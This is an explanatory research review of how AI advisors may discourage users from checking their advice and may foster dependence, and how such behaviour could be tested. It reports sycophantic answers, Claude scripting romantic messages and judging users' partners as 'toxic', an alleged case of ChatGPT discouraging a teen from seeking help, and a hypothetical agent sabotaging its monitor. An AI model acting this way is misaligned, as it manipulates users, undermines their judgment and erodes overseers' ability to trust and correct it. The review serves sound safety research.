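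Some tests apply milder pressure to a wider range of behavior. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with teenage or adult users. The benchmark has 809 criteria, each describing something a model should or shouldn't do. In one example, which matches the last row of the table, guiding a student toward her own solution counts as beneficial, and completing the task without teaching her counts as harmful.

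Models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1%. These averages cover subjects as different as privacy, bias and physical safety, so the 53.1% does not measure how often models avoided discouraging second opinions or building dependence. Scores on a single criterion are also imprecise, because the totals work out to six conversations per model per criterion. A model that avoided a harm in three of six could have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Experts reviewed a sample of cases, and their majority judgment matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of them.

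Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue for testing whole conversations because some behavior becomes concerning only when repeated. Writing "I'm always here if you want to talk" once is not unusual, but a model that writes it whenever the user mentions a friend may be drawing her away from other people. Six turns leave little room for such a pattern to emerge. Because its users are simulated, the benchmark measures only the model's behavior, not the effect on real relationships, and it doesn't identify what causes the behavior.

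### What turns up in ordinary use

To find out how often real conversations could undermine users' judgment, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic. Sharma and McCain wrote the paper as Anthropic researchers, so this is partly a developer's study of its own product. An automated tool designed to protect privacy rated each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

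- Reality distortion: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values.

The word "potential" is there because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Severe reality distortion was the most common severe problem, but it occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects, including relationships and health, where a right answer is hardest to look up.

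None of the three categories measures discouragement directly, but some of the recorded patterns resemble forms in the table. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one. This is a clear case of finishing a task without teaching the user to do it, though the users had asked for the messages, some of them explicitly ("give me the script").

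In other conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. A user who accepts such a judgment of her partner has less reason to ask for his side of the story, which makes the judgment a kind of disparagement. Claude has only the user's account, though some of its judgments may be right.

In a few transcripts, users reported sending messages that Claude had drafted and regretting it afterwards, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. These reports are direct evidence of harm to individuals, but they can't show how common such harm is, since most users who regretted a message would have no reason to come back and tell Claude.

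The design also misses some ways an assistant could cultivate dependence. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user's reliance grew from week to week. An assistant could make a user slightly more dependent in each of a hundred conversations without any of them looking severe. They also don't count loss of skill as disempowering unless the skill matters for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values.

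The trend over time comes from a different dataset, conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute it to any model. The mix of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and so confided in it more.

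In the same feedback, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline in all three categories. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training in place of human raters. Developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes gave higher scores to the more disempowering answers.

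Both results are relevant to the cause, but they concern rewards for user approval, not rewards for getting users to follow advice. They suggest that training on immediate ratings could strengthen these patterns or at least fail to remove them. The users who later regretted their messages, for example, might well have given a thumbs-up at the time. Neither result shows that such training produced the patterns in Claude.

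### Flattery and the other person's side

Claude's users chose their own conversations, so a high rating might reflect the kind of person who asks for a script. Randomized experiments avoid this problem. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted an AI more and had a stronger intention to use it again when it took their side in a quarrel.

The replies also changed how people saw the quarrel. In one experiment, 804 participants read an imagined conflict and a single reply. Those who read the flattering reply rated the user's behavior as more justified, by about two points on a seven-point scale. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds, and the gap was about one point. Participants who received flattering replies were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in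 the second.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for a reason in the replies. The flattering AI was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, so it suggests an explanation but doesn't establish one. Still, the omission accompanied a measurable effect. Someone who has quarreled with her sister can get a different account of events by calling her sister, but an answer that never mentions the sister's view doesn't prompt her to call.

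The researchers in these experiments set up one AI to flatter and the other not to, so the cause of the flattery is known. No reward for compliance was involved, and nothing in the setup told the AI to keep people away from anyone. An assistant built only to take the user's side may still leave out the person best placed to disagree with her. The experiments measured participants' intentions right after one conversation and did not track whether they later called the other person.

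Ordinary models also give flattering answers. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, 51% of a model's answers were that the poster was not at fault. Reddit votes are only one standard of fairness, but the posters had asked a crowd for a second opinion, and a chatbot's answer would have contradicted it about half the time.

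### When the assistant does recommend a professional

Much of what chatbots write encourages second opinions rather than discouraging them. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases, such as a man or woman who has been depressed for four months. They wrote each case in three versions, as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking, and collected 35,055 answers. Many models answered clinicians as colleagues and gave laypeople simpler, more hedged advice.

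This is some evidence against a general habit of shutting out professionals. An advisor that discouraged laypeople from checking its answers would be expected to sound most certain with them, since they are the least able to catch its mistakes. But the audit covers only default behavior in reply to a single message. The researchers queried the models through the developers' APIs, without the standing instructions that companies normally add to their chatbots, and no patient read or acted on the answers.

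A hedge or referral can also accompany advice that undermines it. When the question asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, models more often named options they had rated below zero for the same case, usually with conditions. A user who remembers the drug but forgets the condition is left with an option the model rated poorly. Similarly, a complete schedule for changing a dose gives the user everything she needs to go ahead without a doctor, even if the next line mentions consulting one.

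Even a sincere referral carries little information if it appears everywhere. Suppose one health question in twenty needs a doctor. If an assistant adds "please consult a professional" to every answer, a user who reads the line learns nothing from it, and the chance that her question is one of the serious ones remains 5%. If the assistant adds the line to 90% of serious questions and 10% of the others, reading it raises the chance to 32%:

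(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

The selective assistant also misses one serious question in ten. A developer worried about those misses has good reason to print the advice to see a provider under every answer, but users may then learn to skip it. Others may be unable to follow it, because the cost of seeing a provider led them to ask an AI.

Referrals may also become rarer as a conversation goes on. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help but had also discouraged him from seeking it. The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death* quotes the company's reply that its safeguards, which include referring people to helplines, work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions". The reply includes no figures. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a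 related finding that 15 models did about 39% worse on ordinary tasks when the instructions came over several turns instead of one.

An audit of opening messages can't detect this decline, which would affect the people who rely on a chatbot most. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, sometimes over several hours at a stretch. ChatGPT sometimes referred her to a medical professional when she was worried, but she had to weigh those referrals against its day-by-day plan and its repeated assurances that nothing was wrong.

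## Tests that separate a strategy from sound advice

Bowen Wan had her own reasons to avoid doctors, so ChatGPT's remarks about them may only have repeated what she already believed. Most transcripts leave room for this kind of doubt. If an assistant tells the woman with stomach pain, "Your pharmacist will only read you the leaflet," there are at least four possible explanations:

- Poor rival: the pharmacist really would add nothing, so the warning is honest.
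- Echo: the user complained about pharmacists first, and the assistant agreed with her.
- Stray habit: the model picked up the phrase from its training text, and its use has nothing to do with whether she checks.
- Reinforcement: training made such sentences more common because users who read them followed the advice more often.

A sentence that discourages outside checks is part of a strategy only if training reinforced it, and even then the model may not intend anything. The explanations can overlap, because training can only reinforce sentences that the model already writes sometimes, so a reinforced sentence may have begun as an echo or a stray habit. To tell the explanations apart, a tester has to change one circumstance at a time and measure whether the model discourages outside checks more or less often.

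### Where the predictions differ

Under a compliance reward, a sentence that discourages checking increases the reward only when the check would have changed the user's mind. In the earlier example, the assistant was right 90% of the time and the pharmacist 80%. A user who always finds out who is right when the two disagree never drops the assistant's correct advice, but drops 80% of its wrong advice. Even a user who flips a coin whenever they disagree drops 40% of the wrong advice and 10% of the correct advice.

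Compliance training should therefore lead the assistant to discourage verification mostly when it is wrong. This requires some signal inside the model, such as uncertainty, that distinguishes its mistakes from its correct answers. Without one, the assistant would discourage verification equally often whether it was right or wrong, and the behavior would look like an incidental habit.

The prediction about rivals depends more on how the user settles disagreements. If she always finds out who is right, she rejects 8 in 100 of the assistant's recommendations after consulting a pharmacist who is right 80% of the time, and 6 in 100 after consulting a source that is right 60% of the time. If she flips a coin, she rejects 13 with the pharmacist and 21 with the less accurate source, because that source contradicts the assistant more often. But when the assistant is wrong, both kinds of user reject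 its advice more often if they consult the more accurate rival. Tests should use those cases, since honest warnings should be rarer when the rival is accurate.

| What the tester changes | Poor rival | Echo | Stray habit | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor is wrong instead of right | Same | Same | Same | More discouragement |
| Rival is accurate instead of poor | Less | Same | Same | At least as much, where the advisor is wrong |
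| User stops expressing distrust of the rival | Same | Less | Same | At least as much |
| More training on compliance | Same | Same | Could drift either way | More |
| Memory across sessions | Same | More, if it stores her distrust | Same | More |
| Outcome reward replaces compliance reward | Same, where the warning is useful | Could drift either way | Could drift either way | Less |

Several of these predictions hold only if other things stay equal. For example, a pharmacist may be worse on the same questions the assistant gets wrong, and then honest warnings against asking a pharmacist would also be more common on those questions.

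### A gap of seven points

The most direct test uses pairs of cases that differ only in whether the advisor is right. The two funds in Greubel and colleagues' experiment would work well. Fund B is the wrong recommendation for someone investing 60 units and the right one for someone investing 73. Only that number changes in the prompt, and the questions are about equally hard because the better fund leaves the investor about 0.4 units ahead in both cases before the index moves. The simulated investor then says she might ask her sister, an accountant, and the tester records whether the assistant discourages her.

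The tester can instruct the model to recommend Fund B, or keep only the pairs in which it does so unprompted. Instructing the model gives the tester more control, but a model that calculates the returns may then have evidence that it is promoting the worse fund. Unprompted recommendations show how the model behaves when the mistake is its own, which is what matters for an ordinary assistant.

Suppose a larger test of this kind finds discouragement in 48 of 400 cases where the advisor is wrong and 20 of 400 where it is right. The rates are 12% and 5%, a gap of 7 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

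√(0.12 × 0.88/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 0.0196

so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 11 points. This calculation treats the 800 replies as independent. If the tester had instead asked 20 questions 20 times each in both groups, and a fifth of the variation lay between questions, the interval would stretch from about −1 to 15 and include no gap at all.

If the cases are independent, the result would be strong evidence that the advisor discourages checking more often when it is wrong. That would count against the explanation that it does so out of habit, at the same rate for all answers. It would also count against the explanation that the advisor is echoing the user's attitude, provided the users' words express the same attitude in both groups. But it would not show that a compliance reward caused the difference, or that any user skipped a check because of the discouragement.

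The model might also just discourage checking more often on hard questions. Suppose it does so in 16% of hard cases, whether its advice is right or wrong, and never in easy ones. If 300 of the wrong cases and 125 of the right ones are hard, it would discourage checking in exactly 48 wrong cases and 20 right ones, even though its behavior depends only on difficulty.

Question type can have a similar effect on omissions. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) checked whether three models' answers to real users' questions included appropriate disclaimers and referrals to professionals. The models failed on 7.3% of questions with a single verifiable answer and 21.3% of those that called for judgment or comparison. If judgment questions made up 80% of an advisor's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, these rates alone would make its failure rate about 5.6 percentage points higher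 for wrong answers than for right ones.

Pairs of equal difficulty, like the two investments, largely remove this problem. For other questions, the tester can ask each one many times, then compare right and wrong answers to questions on which the model's answer varied equally often. Another control keeps the question the same and changes whether the user can check the answer. In one version she says she is about to call the pharmacist, and in the other she says the pharmacy is closed until after her injection is due. A model that is merely defensive should respond in much the same way to both. If reinforcement produced the discouragement, the model should discourage her more when she can still call.

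Finding no gap would not rule out a strategy either, because the model may be unable to detect its own mistakes. A rough first test may be possible with existing data. Ceron and colleagues also scored the factual accuracy of answers and made the models' responses available, so other researchers could check whether inaccurate answers omit referrals more often.

### Telling the model how good the rival is

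The tester can vary the rival's quality by putting its record in the prompt. In one version, the pharmacist's advice matched a specialist panel's in 95 of 100 past cases, and in the other it matched in 60. Testing each version with the advisor right and with the advisor wrong gives four groups. The group where the advisor is wrong and the rival is accurate is the most informative, because discouraging a second opinion there harms the user most and does the most to keep the user following the advisor.

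A tester can also compare what the model tells a user about a source with how it rates that source in a separate conversation. Flathers and colleagues used a similar design for treatments, asking for advice and also having 29 of the models rate long lists of options for the same patients from −3 to +3. A tester could replace the treatments with sources of advice, such as a pharmacist, a leaflet, a second chatbot and an online forum. If the model rates the pharmacist at +3 in one conversation and calls her useless in another, the criticism is hard to describe as an honest warning.

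However, some inconsistency is normal. Between 3% and 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments it had rated below zero for the same case. Much of this has an innocent explanation. For example, the models rated deep brain stimulation at −1.8 as an initial treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, yet named it in 95% of answers to a question about procedures. In 382 of the 408 answers that mentioned it, they reserved it for illness that had resisted other treatment. A remark that the pharmacist isn't worth calling "yet" could be conditional in the same way.

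For numerical questions, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) provides a measure of how closely a model follows one source over the others:

source preference index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (the source's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 if it matches the source of interest. Suppose a pharmacist puts the chance that a user's pain is harmless at 30%, other sources average 70%, and the model estimates 40%. The index is then (40 − 70)/(30 − 70) = 0.75. If the model gives the pharmacist that much weight in its own estimate but tells the user to ignore her, the poor-rival explanation (that she is an unreliable source) looks weak.

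Testing for an echo is simpler, because the tester only has to delete the user's complaint about pharmacists and run the conversation again. Anthropic has automated this kind of investigation with a system that looks for unexpected behavior in transcripts, edits the prompt and measures whether the behavior changes. The researchers don't treat even a compelling explanation as ground truth, and use the measured effects of the edits for evaluation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a reporting format that lists every supported cause with the edit that changed the behavior and every refuted cause with the edit that didn't. Testers should choose their edits in advance, because with enough attempts they could probably find a prompt change that makes almost any behavior disappear.

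### Changing the reward and the memory

The tests so far can show that discouragement follows the pattern a compliance reward would produce. To show that the reward caused it, a developer would have to train three copies of one model, rewarding one for compliance, one for outcomes, and one for something unrelated, such as tidy formatting. The developer would save versions of each copy at regular intervals during training and run the same paired cases on every version. The copy rewarded for formatting would show how much discouragement changes when the reward is unrelated to it.

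If reinforcement produces the discouragement, the gap in discouragement between cases where the advisor is wrong and cases where it is right should widen in the copy trained on compliance. In the copy trained on outcomes, discouragement should decline where the rival is accurate and users can settle disagreements. It may persist where the rival is poor, because an honest advisor has reason to discourage consulting it. Training also has to run long enough for a sentence with only a weak advantage to become common.

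Comparing public releases can't isolate the effect of a reward. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on behavior that supports users' control over their own lives, including whether they resist requests to become a user's companion or personal adviser. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on resisting these requests and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to a reward. Outside researchers also can't always tell which version they are testing. Only five of the 41 models in Flathers and colleagues' study were dated snapshots, and developers could update some of the others without notice.

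A developer can also compare the model's internal features before and after training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method used at OpenAI to study how bad training in a narrow area can cause broader misbehavior. Researchers find the features that changed most, then strengthen or weaken them to see which affect the behavior. With a compliance-trained advisor, this might show whether discouragement depends on features related to uncertainty, to the rival or only to tone.

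To test the role of memory, the tester would run the same sequence of conversations with memory on and off. The stored facts should include nothing about the user's opinion of doctors, because a model that merely echoed that opinion would produce the same result as one that reinforced it. The test should also compare models trained on single conversations with models trained on whole relationships, since only the second kind of training rewards a model for accepting a worse result in one conversation to cultivate the relationship.

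Oberman's model can help in choosing how long the sequences should be. With the numbers used earlier and γ at 0.95, an advisor gains nothing from cultivating dependence if its memory of the user is wiped every 15 rounds, and gains only a tiny amount if it is wiped every 16. A real experiment would therefore do better to compare, say, 5 rounds with 60.

### Scoring what the assistant left out

All these tests depend on judging whether a reply discourages checking, which is much harder for omissions than for explicit remarks. Flathers and colleagues had pairs of people code the same replies and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.84 for whether a reply advised against a named treatment, but only 0.39 for whether it encouraged the user to consult a professional. The coders found such encouragement in 74%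 of replies, compared with 85% for an AI judge.

One remedy is to decide before the test which check matters in each case. If the leaflet lists stomach pain as a reason to call, the coder only has to record whether the reply mentions the leaflet or the call. By the judge's count, models recommended a professional in 95% of replies to patients and relatives, so a large decline from that baseline after compliance training would be easy to see.

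Testers can also find what a model omits by asking a more direct question. When Flathers and colleagues asked about medication for binge-eating disorder, 79% of replies to patients recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition. When patients asked an open question about what to do, only 18% of replies recommended it, compared with 92% of replies to clinicians. That omission may be reasonable caution about drugs. In a test of discouragement, the open question would be "Should I inject?" and the direct one "Is there anyone I should ask first?" If the model names the pharmacist only when asked directly, the difference between its replies to the two questions measures the omission.

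AI judges make large tests affordable but add their own errors. Human labels confirmed 87% of the failures that Ceron and colleagues' judge flagged, but the judge missed a quarter of the failures that humans had labelled. Human raters are also an imperfect standard. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate how well replies supported users' control, and their AI judge agreed with the average human score better than individual raters did (an alpha of 0.58 against 0.32).

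Errors that the judge shares with the advisor are more serious. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Such a judge might accept a discouraging sentence as sound advice in exactly the cases where the advisor is wrong. Suppose the advisor discourages checking in 12% of the cases where it is wrong and 5% of the cases where it is right. If the judge catches 60% of the discouraging sentences in the wrong cases and 90% in the right ones, the measured rates would be 7.2% and 4.5%, and the gap would shrink from 7 percentage points to 2.7.

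Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all nine judges it tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior tend to match the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same samples don't. It is safer to determine correctness from an answer key, ask the judge only whether the reply steers the user away from a named check, and have people code separate samples of the right and wrong cases.

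### Behavior and intent

Even if every result favored reinforcement, the results would not show what, if anything, the model was trying to do. Aditya and Gerson, in *why did my model do that*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent might be scheming against its developers or might have made a mistake, and the two explanations call for very different fixes. *Model Incrimination* uses six environments in which models do concerning things to practice investigating the causes, and its protocol begins with generating hypotheses.

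The distinction matters most when the developer tries to fix the problem. One possible test is to forbid the model to comment on pharmacists, without training it further, and look for other forms of discouragement. If the discouragement is a narrow habit, it should stop. If the model starts inventing deadlines instead, the cause is broader than a habitual phrase, though it could still be a general habit of insistence.

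Reading the motive from the model's internals is not yet a reliable alternative to testing its behavior. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods for matching internal features to everyday ideas such as beliefs and goals are too fragile, and calls for combining them with severe tests of behavior in many contexts. Still, a developer who finds that the model discourages second opinions more with compliance training and less under an outcome reward has a reason to change the reward, whatever the model intended.

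### Following users from the first session

To find out whether real people check an AI advisor's answers less, a developer needs logs that record when users open a cited source, paste in another opinion or report what a doctor told them. Tests on simulated users can't show this. The logs won't include a phone call to a pharmacist unless the user mentions it, so some users would also have to keep a short diary.

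Less checking can be a sensible response to good advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. Usage logs can measure only reliance. A developer can narrow down why users check less by comparing topics. If checking falls from 40% to 20% on drug questions while the assistant's accuracy there rises from 85% to 95%, users may have noticed the improvement. If checking falls just as far on contracts, where accuracy has stayed at 85%, improvement there can't be the reason.

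Users might check the assistant's work on contracts less often because they have discovered it is better at contracts than they first assumed. If they are learning where it is reliable, they should keep checking where it isn't, so a larger share of their remaining checks should find a mistake. If the assistant mainly discourages checks where it has made mistakes, that share would fall. The cleanest test would be to remove discouraging sentences from the replies shown to a random half of users and compare the two halves.

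Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, show that researchers can track users' reliance on AI over years. They classified personal questions by whether the user asked the AI for a judgment or decision ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") or for help reaching her own. Fifty-two people donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and the share that asked for a judgment or decision rose over that period. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their own most common kind of request, so surveys are a poor substitute for logs. But many of these questions have no correct answer, so the data can't show whether the extra reliance was justified.

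Two other results from Cheng and colleagues show how hard it is to infer a cause from reliance alone. They analyzed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced AI. Requests for judgments and decisions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one, so two opposite styles had nearly the same effect. In a separate experiment with 520 participants, such requests made up 20.0% of messages when people knew they were talking to an AI and 11.1% when they believed the AI was a person. Users' expectations may therefore change how much they rely on an advisor even if the advisor behaves the same way, although the AI may also have written differently when playing a person.

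Measurement should start with a user's first sessions, because an advisor that builds dependence may do so mostly in early conversations. In the earlier example with 64 rounds of cultivation, an auditor who samples only later conversations will find only plain answers. Measuring from the start also shows how often users checked the assistant's advice before it could influence them, and includes users who soon left.

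Evaluators should test how well a user makes decisions alone during the early sessions, then repeat the test later with the assistant switched off. Sharma and colleagues graded dependence in transcripts on a scale from treating AI as "one tool among many" to being unable to function without it. But a user who has become dependent without noticing may write nothing that would raise her grade. Taking the assistant away for a few randomly chosen sessions would show whether she still makes good decisions, and whether she goes back to calling her pharmacist or just waits for the assistant to return.

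People can lose practice with any useful tool, so worse decisions without the assistant would not be enough to show a strategy. A test has to compare the unaided decisions of people who had used one of two equally accurate assistants, one trained on whether users follow its advice and the other on how their decisions turn out. Flathers, Sturgeon, Ceron, Cheng and their colleagues measured referrals, support for users' control and reliance, but none of them trained an advisor on whether users accept its advice or took an advisor away from its users. Such a test should use practice questions, because withdrawing advice from someone with a real symptom could harm them.

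## Evidence that AI help weakens the skills needed to check it

A person who makes poor decisions without her AI assistant may have lost a skill, never acquired it, or stopped making the effort to use it. The difference affects how easily she could recover. A pharmacist who has forgotten how to work out doses by hand needs practice, and a student who has always had an assistant needs teaching. Someone who has only stopped paying attention may just need a reason to start again.

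Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use similar categories for medical training. They distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire a skill, and "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill but appears to have learned properly.

### Doing a task and judging an answer

Checking someone else's answer can take a different skill from producing one. The woman with stomach pain can't diagnose herself, but she can notice that "this is common in the first weeks" doesn't fit pain that began after six months. Spotting omissions takes nearly the same skill as producing the answer. She would more or less have to recompile a list of drug interactions to find out whether it was complete.

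How well someone judges answers depends on how often she rejects wrong ones and how often she rejects right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. In her first month, a user rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. A year later, she rejects 2 of the wrong answers and 1 of the right ones. She now misses twice as many mistakes, but she may be hardly any worse at telling right from wrong. Psychologists measure that ability with

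d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Her d′ is about 1.5 in the first month and 1.4 a year later, so she has mostly become more trusting. If she had instead rejected 2 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, which is 20% of each, d′ would be zero and her rejections would carry no information.

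A researcher who counts only missed mistakes therefore can't tell a lost skill from an unused one.

### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate reflects skill at finding growths more than skill at judging the AI's output, but a doctor can catch a growth the AI missed only by searching for it.

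Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

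Some later accounts misdescribe this study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, reports a decrease after the withdrawal of AI, especially among less experienced endoscopists. But the centers never withdrew the AI during the study, and all the endoscopists were experienced. Because they still had AI on other days, they may simply have searched less intently without it. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that overreliance leaves doctors less motivated and less focused. In that case, the doctors would have kept the skill but stopped fully using it. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma.

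The drop may also have causes unrelated to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Either a heavier schedule or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for could explain both lower rates.

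The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women performed about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall drop. Rates fell most at the two centers where they were initially highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination didn't change.

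*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified this as the only study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI. But two other colonoscopy studies are relevant, and neither found a decline.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the center installed AI continued to improve in the rooms without it. The others did not improve or decline significantly.

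*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which requires no laboratory result. Among inexperienced endoscopists, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the two periods without AI did not detectably differ.

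| Study | Endoscopists | AI during the later unaided examinations | Unaided detection, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | In use on other days | 28.4%, then 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | In use in other rooms | Maintained, and rising among the better detectors |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | Removed | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
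| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | Removed | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is removed, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. But this doesn't explain why unaided detection did not decline at Okumura's center, where AI remained in use.

Neither null result is decisive. AI did not raise detection among Pedersen's experienced endoscopists even while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their results are also consistent with a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced endoscopists gained well over a year of practice between the two unaided periods, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the second period. Okumura's team included developers of the AI system, as the *Endoscopy* editorial points out.

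### Learning something new with an assistant

Studies of students and trainees mostly test never-skilling. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group practiced math problems with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, another used a guarded version that drew on teachers' hints and was instructed not to give away the answer, and a control group practiced without AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded one by 127%.

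All the students then took an exam without AI. Both chatbot groups had made large gains during practice, but on the exam those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used the guarded one scored about the same as the control group. The exam tested problem-solving soon after practice, so it provides little evidence about whether the students could find a mistake in somebody else's solution or how they would have done months later.

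In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skills closer to those needed for verification. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellows program. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request.

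Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills Shen and Tamkin consider most important for overseeing AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code, partly because small syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI or a web search.

In its summary of the trial, Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI, though the company describes it as 17% lower. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Those without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught them to debug.

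Participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks, and the instructions to work as fast as possible may have encouraged them to paste in code they hadn't read. They also didn't have to review the assistant's code and decide whether to accept it. The trial therefore measures the knowledge programmers would need to check an AI's work, but not how well they check it.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no harm to beginners who trained with Codex, an early code generator. They produced more correct code during training than beginners who trained without it, and did about as well once they lost access to it. A week later they scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant.

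*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a signature of AI use in their practice records. A stronger signature went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. For newer users who reached one of those contests, a larger shift toward the signature went with better performance without AI. The study is observational, and people reach elite contests because they have acquired the skill, so the contests may select those who use AI well.

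### What separates harmful help from harmless help

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their participants and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
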